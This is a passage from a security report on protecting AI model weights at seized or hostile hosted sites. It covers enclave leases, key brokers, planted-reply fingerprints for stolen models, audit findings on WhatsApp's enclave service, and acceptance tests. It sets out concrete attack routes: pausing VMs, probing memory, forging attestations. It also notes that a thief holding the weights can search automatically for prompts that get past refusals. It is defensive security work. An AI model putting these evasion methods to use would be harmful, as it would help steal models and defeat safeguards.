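The developer will rarely have proof that a captor has read the weights, so it needs rules for when to assume that this has happened. The developer should write them before any seizure, because a company that has just lost a site will be tempted to assume the weights are safe.

| What the developer knows | Working assumption |
|---|---|
| Every server was off before the takeover, with no sealed keys, no local broker and no earlier irregularities | The captor has ciphertext only |
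| Enclaves were running, and their leases have since ended | Exposed: a capable state may obtain the weights |
| The site has sealed keys or a working broker | Exposed indefinitely, and stolen once anyone finds a usable flaw in the image or the chips |
| A duplicate chip identity, a forged request, or a chip that went missing and came back | Stolen, from the date of the first irregularity |
| Someone finds the model running elsewhere | Stolen |

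The second row will be the most common. When a lease ends, the approved program should have erased the weights, but the developer can't confirm that it did. A captor may have paused the machine first. If the captor is an ordinary company or an armed group without chip laboratories, the developer can reasonably hope the weights are safe. If the captor is a state with advanced laboratories, the developer should change the weights' status from "exposed" to "stolen" after a fixed period, perhaps six months, unless it has learned that the machines lost power early on.

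If the developer treats the weights as stolen, it should tell its own government and the people who would face the consequences, who might include operators of critical networks if the model is good at cyberattacks.

The developer should also strengthen the safeguards on its public service. Someone with the weights can run an automated search for prompts that get past the model's refusals, with no limit on attempts, and then try them on the copy that the developer runs for customers. Until a newer model replaces that copy, the classifiers around it have to catch more of what the model fails to refuse.

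The developer can use the key service's log to help date a theft. If the first irregularity in the log was in March and the seizure was in October, everything the site ran since March is suspect, including models the developer had withdrawn by October.

### New keys at the other sites

If every site has its own A and B, losing one site doesn't expose the keys of the others. The developer still has to replace anything the sites shared, such as a key that signs renewals or a gateway certificate whose private key was on a machine at the seized site.

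Much more work follows if all ten sites used the same A, because the developer then has to remove it from the other nine in this order:

1. Encrypt the weights again under nine new keys, one for each remaining site. At two gigabytes per second, this takes about 75 minutes in total.
2. Send each site its new file. Nine terabytes take two hours over one 10-gigabit line.
3. Restart the enclaves in groups, so that they load the new file and lose the old key.
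4. Destroy every remaining copy of the old A, including those in backups.

The fourth step protects the ciphertext the captor holds, but it fails if any copy of A survives. Sealed keys make it hard to guarantee that no copy does, because a host may have kept an old copy of a disk.

If the captor already has the weights, new keys won't keep the model from it, because every site uses the same model. New keys may still protect the model from other thieves. If the captor got in through a weakness in one type of chip, other sites with that chip are vulnerable too, and the developer should consider moving its most capable models off those sites before changing any keys.

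### Recognizing a stolen model

A developer that suspects theft will want to know whether a model offered elsewhere is its own. How well it can tell depends on how much of that model it can examine.

A developer that has a suspect model's weight file can tell with near certainty whether the model was derived from its own. Retraining usually changes each weight only slightly, so a modified copy still resembles the original far more closely than a separately trained model would. But thieves seldom publish stolen weights, so the developer will usually only be able to send the model questions and read its answers.

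Before deployment, the developer can prepare to identify a stolen copy by training the model to answer, say, 20 meaningless prompts with 20 specific secret phrases. Suppose an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering any one of these prompts with the right phrase. The chance that it would get five or more of the 20 right is about 1 in 65 billion. If the thief's retraining had a 50% chance of erasing each reply, a stolen copy would still give at least five of them 99.4% of the time. Both figures assume that the replies are independent, but thorough retraining could erase most of them together.

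If the developer plants different replies at each site, a match also identifies the site that lost the weights. This matters because a stolen copy doesn't prove that the enclaves failed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an insecure backup can defeat all the protection around the running model.

| Method | What the developer needs | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | The suspect file | Very high, even after moderate retraining |
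| Planted replies | Permission to send prompts | A match is strong evidence, but a failure to match proves little |
| Comparing style and typical errors | Many answers | Weak, because a distilled model can share them |
| Watermarks added while the model writes | Text from the suspect model | Poor, because a thief with the weights can switch them off |

Each test shows its prompts to the operator of the suspect model, who can then train the model not to give the planted replies, so the developer should use only a few prompts at a time. If a captor runs the model on a closed network for its own analysts, the developer has nothing to test, so even years without a match would not rule out a theft.

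### Reusing returned machines

A host may return the site, or a new government may invite the developer back. The machines could then pass every attestation and still be unsafe, because attestation covers the software but not who has had access to the hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* treats custody and physical integrity as a separate layer that chip makers don't supply. According to the post, the attacks of 2025 refuted the argument that a valid attestation implies an untampered machine.

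After TEE.fail, Elod asked on Intel's forum whether Intel's recovery procedures, combined with a physical audit and locking the machine away, could ensure that nobody had compromised the CPU's key beforehand. The forum page shows no reply. An audit can find a probe attached to a memory module, but it can't show whether someone attached one earlier, took the attestation key and removed the probe.

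How much of a server the developer can save depends on the part:

| Part | Can the developer trust it with weights again? |
|---|---|
| Intel CPU | Possibly, after an inspection and a factory reset that gives it a new identity |
| AMD CPU | No, if its root secret may have leaked, because nobody can replace that secret |
| NVIDIA GPU | No, if its identity key may have leaked, because NVIDIA sets it at manufacture |
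| Mainboard, memory modules and management controller | Safer to replace, because tampering is hard to rule out |
| Disks | No, but they are worth copying as evidence before anyone erases them |

Since the GPUs make up most of the cost, a developer that follows these rules will replace nearly everything. At about $400,000 per server, the price the Malaysian customs case suggests, replacing 100 servers would cost about $40 million. The old machines can still run open-weight models or other work that involves no secrets, as long as they stay off the developer's internal network and every list of chips that may receive a key.

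## Testing two designs against the same seizure

Comparing two designs for the same imagined site shows the effect of the earlier choices. The site runs 100 copies of a model on 100 servers, and the same captor attacks it in both cases. All figures for the site, the captor and the schedule are assumptions.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Key service | The developer's own, abroad | A broker in an enclave inside the building |
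| Restart with the link down | The model stays off | The broker releases the key for 30 days after its last contact with the developer |
| Four-hour lease | The developer renews it every ten minutes | The broker renews it every ten minutes |
| Requests | The model answers only what the developer's gateway has signed | The model answers any request from the local network |

The encrypted model takes up one terabyte. Each copy can produce 5,717 tokens a second, the speed Asad and Grunseid measured for MiniMax-M2.7. No machine has a sealed key. The captor understands both designs but did not tamper with any chip before seizing the building.

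### The seizure

The captor cuts every link at hour 0, just after the enclaves renew their leases, and replaces the guards at hour 1. In Design A, it pauses ten virtual machines at hour 2, before their leases end. In Design B, the broker keeps renewing the leases, so the captor leaves every copy running. In both designs, it switches 20 unpaused servers off and on again at hour 24, and moves ten of those 20 to a laboratory on day 10.

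| Time | The captor in Design A | The captor in Design B | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Holds 100 running copies, which stop answering within two minutes | Holds 100 running copies and can ask them anything | A: whether any server gets the key again. B: nothing in the building |
| Hour 1 | Can pause servers to keep their weights in memory | Has up to 2.1 billion tokens of answers | The same |
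| Hour 4 | Holds decrypted weights only on the ten paused servers | Has up to 8.2 billion tokens, and every copy is still running | The same |
| Hour 24 | Has 20 restarted servers that can't load the model | Has 20 restarted servers with the model loaded again | A: it can destroy every key for the site. B: it can destroy its own copies but not the broker's |
| Day 10 | Has ten servers in a laboratory with encrypted files | Can run the model in the laboratory | The same |
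| Day 30 | Has about four paused servers that have not crashed | Has up to 1.4 trillion tokens, and the broker stops | The same |

In both designs, the developer can also protect its other sites at any time by canceling the seized site's passwords and moving the other sites to a new image.

In Design A, the need for signed requests stops the captor long before the leases end. A captor with enough freshly signed requests saved could generate at most 69 million tokens in the first two minutes (100 copies × 5,717 tokens per second × 120 seconds). After that, it would still have the 100 working copies but couldn't use them.

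The host's best option is to pause some of the servers so that they can't erase their weights, then attack their chips in place with the power on. It couldn't fit a probe under a memory module without first switching the server off, which would clear the weights. If paused servers crash about once a month, as busy servers do, about four of ten paused servers would still hold weights on day 30.

The new guards at hour 1 make no difference to either design. By then the developer has heard nothing for an hour, which on the earlier odds means a 0.06% chance of a seizure. In Design A the developer doesn't have to decide anything, because the model stops by default. In Design B even a developer that was certain of a seizure couldn't reach the broker to stop it.

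The restarts at hour 24 do the most damage in Design B. While the power is off, a captor can put probes under the memory modules. When the server restarts, it still passes attestation, and the broker sends key A to a machine whose memory traffic the captor is recording. The TEE.fail attack worked this way. A captor with 20 servers and 30 days can keep trying until the attack works, so the developer should treat the weights as stolen from the first day. In Design A, the same probes record nothing of value because no key arrives.

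The "local" condition is weak because an attestation contains no location. On day 10, the captor can connect the laboratory to the broker over a private line and start the model there. Specialists could then work on the GPUs themselves, with 20 days left before the broker's authority expires.

When that authority ends on day 30, the remaining copies erase their weights within four hours. By then the captor could have collected 1.4 trillion tokens. Alibaba would have taken about as many, 1.5 trillion, from Claude between May and July 2026 if its exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens.

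### The same site during a ten-day cable cut

Now suppose a ship's anchor breaks the site's only cable, repairs take ten days, and nobody seizes the site. Customers inside the country normally use 30% of the site's capacity.

| | Design A | Design A with a satellite link | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service to local customers | Stops after two minutes | Continues | Continues |
| Answers lost, at 1,000 tokens each | 148 million | Few | None |
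| Servers that crash during the cut | Stay off | Restart | Restart |
| After the repair | Up to 83 minutes to reload every server | Nothing to reload | Nothing to reload |

Under Design A, an ordinary accident would leave users without the model for ten days. The signed requests would cause only about the first four hours of this outage, because the leases would have stopped the model after that anyway. But the requests would stop it suddenly, so a hospital that had built the model into its work would need a substitute within minutes. Under Design B, the hospital's staff would notice nothing. About 33 servers would crash and restart during the ten days, and the broker would approve each restart.

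A satellite link removes most of this drawback. At 30% of capacity, the site gives about 172 answers a second. If each answer needs a 500-byte permission, the link must carry about 0.7 megabits a second, which a modest satellite terminal can handle. The site would have to collect and relay its customers' hashes, because the customers couldn't reach the gateway themselves. A captor could still disconnect the terminal, and Design A would then stop as before.

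Without the satellite, the choice depends on how much worse a stolen model is than a ten-day outage. Suppose a site suffers such a cut once in ten years and a seizure once in a thousand years. Design A then leads to an average of 0.1 outages per year, and Design B to 0.001 thefts. Design A is the better choice if a theft does more than 100 times the damage of an outage. If an outage costs $10 million, a theft would have to cost more than $1 billion for Design A to be better.

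War changes that ratio. If it makes seizures 50 times as common and long cuts 10 times as common, Design A is better when a theft does more than 20 times the damage of an outage.

### If the host stole an attestation key a month earlier

Suppose that 30 days before the cut, the host took one enrolled server offline under the pretext of maintenance and extracted its CPU's attestation key. The host can now forge attestations that appear to come from a chip on the developer's list.

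| Protection | Host uses the stolen key before the cut, in either design | Host waits until after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| List of enrolled chips | Fails | Fails |
| Closed key service | Comes too late | Holds in A, missing in B |
| Leases and signed requests | Don't affect weights copied outside an enclave | The same in B. In A the host gets no key to copy them with |
| Weights split among four servers under four keys | Limits the host to a quarter of the model | The same in B, and not needed in A |
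| Release log | May show an odd restart | Stays with the developer in A and with the captor in B |
| Separate keys for each site | Other sites' encrypted files stay closed | The same |

Design A is still much safer if the host waits. But a host that understands the system will act before the cut, while the developer's own service will still send it the key. The forged request would look like one of about 100 restarts that month, so only inspectors at the repair would have a good chance of preventing the theft.

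*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), Trail of Bits' security audit of a system that runs AI on WhatsApp messages inside enclaves, warns that keys from compromised AMD processors are freely available online. AMD still issues certificates for those chips. The WhatsApp app accepted any AMD chip, so someone inside Meta could have used one of those keys to read messages.

The chip list blocks those public keys, as long as none of the chips is on it. Meta responded by publishing the identities of its authorized machines in an outside log. The auditors considered the problem only partly resolved, and Meta plans to add a proof of each machine's identity that a verifier can check.

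### Published audits and drills

No developer is publicly known to have rehearsed the seizure of a hosted site. Systems that hide weights from their host are already on sale, such as the one from Dell and SpaceXAI that NVIDIA lists, but no outside audit or red-team test (a staged attack) of such a system appears to be public.

The closest published evidence comes from AI services that use enclaves to protect their users' messages. Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's service before it launched and found 28 problems, eight of them severe (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). By launch, Meta had fixed 16 completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

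Two of the severe weaknesses would be disastrous at a hosted site, because the host could exploit them without touching the chips. In the first, the enclave read a settings file after the hardware had taken its measurements. An insider could add a line to that file that made the enclave load other code at startup, and the attestation would still be valid. A host could do the same to load a program that copies the weights.

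In the second case, the enclave trusted the hypervisor's list of attached hardware. A false entry could describe a device with permission to read any part of the enclave's memory. Meta now restricts what the settings file can contain, and its startup program checks the hardware list.

The auditors also asked Meta to have the app reject enclaves started with weak hardware settings. One such setting allows add-on memory devices, which an attacker could use to feed old data back into the enclave. According to Trail of Bits, Meta replied that its current Linux kernel didn't support most of the stricter settings. A developer should ask which protections are turned on, because a chip may offer some that the software can't yet require.

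Other reviews leave gaps that matter for weights. NCC Group (2025), another security company, spent 115 person-days reviewing the WhatsApp system. It also spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, Google's similar service for phones, but that review (*Public Report*, 2025) excluded the underlying AMD SEV-SNP platform, the layer a hostile host would attack. Trail of Bits lists a September 2026 audit of the Google service's server-side memory.

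*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study by outside researchers, reports that NVIDIA's driver encrypts its messages to the GPU but leaves the data that organizes the message queue readable. The researchers located the queue in a large memory by searching for a table whose first entry is its own address. A host that can find the queue might be able to delay the commands that erase the weights, so a test of erasure should include an attempt to block them.

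### Acceptance tests

The chip maker's checklist alone isn't enough to judge such a system. NVIDIA publishes nine acceptance tests for virtual machines and a matching set for containers. They check, for example, that the system withholds the key if the image has been altered, the GPU is in the wrong mode or the collateral has expired. None of them times the erasure of a running model, restores a snapshot, presents an unenrolled chip or rehearses a seizure.

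Trail of Bits concluded that Meta could have caught many of the WhatsApp problems through negative testing, which feeds a system bad inputs and checks that it refuses them. The first six tests below work that way, and the seventh tests people. The time limits are suggestions for a system with four-hour leases and signed requests.

| Test | Pass condition | Expected result in Design B |
|---|---|---|
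| Cut the link and time the erasure | Answers stop within two minutes, and no readable weights remain one minute after the lease ends | Fails, because it runs for 30 days |
| Replay old evidence | The key service refuses yesterday's attestation, and the enclave refuses yesterday's renewal and yesterday's signed request | Passes for attestations and renewals, but requests carry no signature |
| Restore a snapshot | Neither a saved virtual machine nor an old copy of the disk gives access to the key | Passes, but the broker will issue the key again anyway |
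| Present an unenrolled chip | The service refuses a genuine chip of the right model running the approved image | Passes |
| Serve stale revocation data | The verifier refuses data past its age limit, even after the host sets its clock back | Passes, but accepts a revoked chip until the limit |
| Restart an old image | The service refuses every retired build, even after the developer restores the service from a backup | Passes only for builds retired before the cut |
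| Run a staff duress drill | The alarm reaches the person on duty abroad within five minutes, and the employee's screen looks normal | Passes only while the link works |

NVIDIA's first test uses a sample key that protects nothing, and the other tests should also use dummy data. The developer can load a fake model of the right size, filled with a pattern that is easy to search for, so that a failed test doesn't reveal any secrets.

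A refusal to release the key should count as a pass only if the logged reason is the one being tested. A tester who mistypes a password also gets no key, but that doesn't show whether the chip list works.

**Erasure.** Nobody can look inside a production enclave to see whether the weights are gone. The developer can measure when the hosted site stops answering, then repeat the test on an identical server at its own premises with debug mode on and the fake model loaded. After the lease ends, the developer searches that server's CPU and GPU memory for the pattern. It should also pause the virtual machine until the lease has run out, then resume it and check that the machine erases the weights before answering anything. The pattern will stay in memory during the pause, and the developer should record that as a known limit.

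One successful trial isn't enough, because a captor needs only one server that fails to erase. If each server has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of 100 fails is 63%. To be 95% confident that the chance of any failure across the whole site is below 5%, the developer needs about 5,840 erasures in a row without a failure.

The key service sets the length of each lease, so the same image can be tested faster with five-minute leases. If each reload takes eight minutes, ten servers would finish the tests in a little over five days. Those figures assume that failures are independent, so they are little help in estimating the risk of a bug that affects every server at once.

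The WhatsApp system failed the replay test when the auditors examined it. Its attestations contained the enclave's public key but no random number from the user's app, so an attacker who broke into an enclave once could have reused its attestation indefinitely. Meta now includes a random number from each connection in the attestation.

The tester should also send one signed request to all 100 copies, and only one should answer. Spina and colleagues warn of a related weakness in TLS, the standard encryption for web connections. TLS can let a returning client send data before the connection is fully set up, and an attacker can resend that early data, sometimes to a different server. The simplest remedy is to turn off early data.

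The tester takes a snapshot of a running virtual machine just after a lease renewal, waits for the lease to end and tries to restore the snapshot. The tester then repeats the test with a copy of the disk. The link to the key service should stay cut throughout so that the enclave can't request a new key.

A good way to test unenrolled chips is to use a spare server that the developer owns but has left off the list of approved chips. Everything except the chip's identity should match an approved server, so that only its absence from the list can cause a refusal.

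To test how each design handles stale revocation data, the tester needs a certificate that has actually been revoked. A developer can create its own test certificates, revoke one, and then send the verifier the last status response from before the revocation. The developer should use a separate test policy that trusts those certificates and can release only the sample key.

This test can conflict with ordinary maintenance advice. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells operators to "preserve rollback values" when they update an image, so they can go back if the new one fails. If the old measurements stay on the approved list, a captor can also return to the old image. The developer should move them to an archive and require two people to approve them again before they go back on the list.

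The same test should cover old firmware that reports a newer version number. The WhatsApp app read the firmware version from the attestation, where compromised firmware could write any number. Meta now checks that number against AMD's certificate, which compromised firmware can't change. This check isn't enough on the Milan chips that BadFuse broke.

Only volunteers should take part in the duress-code test, and the host's guards must know about it, because a convincing raid could get someone shot. An actor in a meeting room can play the soldier, watch the employee type a code, and then guess whether it was the safe code or the duress code. Over 20 rounds with the codes chosen at random, an actor who can't tell them apart will guess right about ten times. Fifteen or more correct guesses would happen by luck only about 2% of the time, and would mean that something on the screen or in the employee's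 manner gives the code away.
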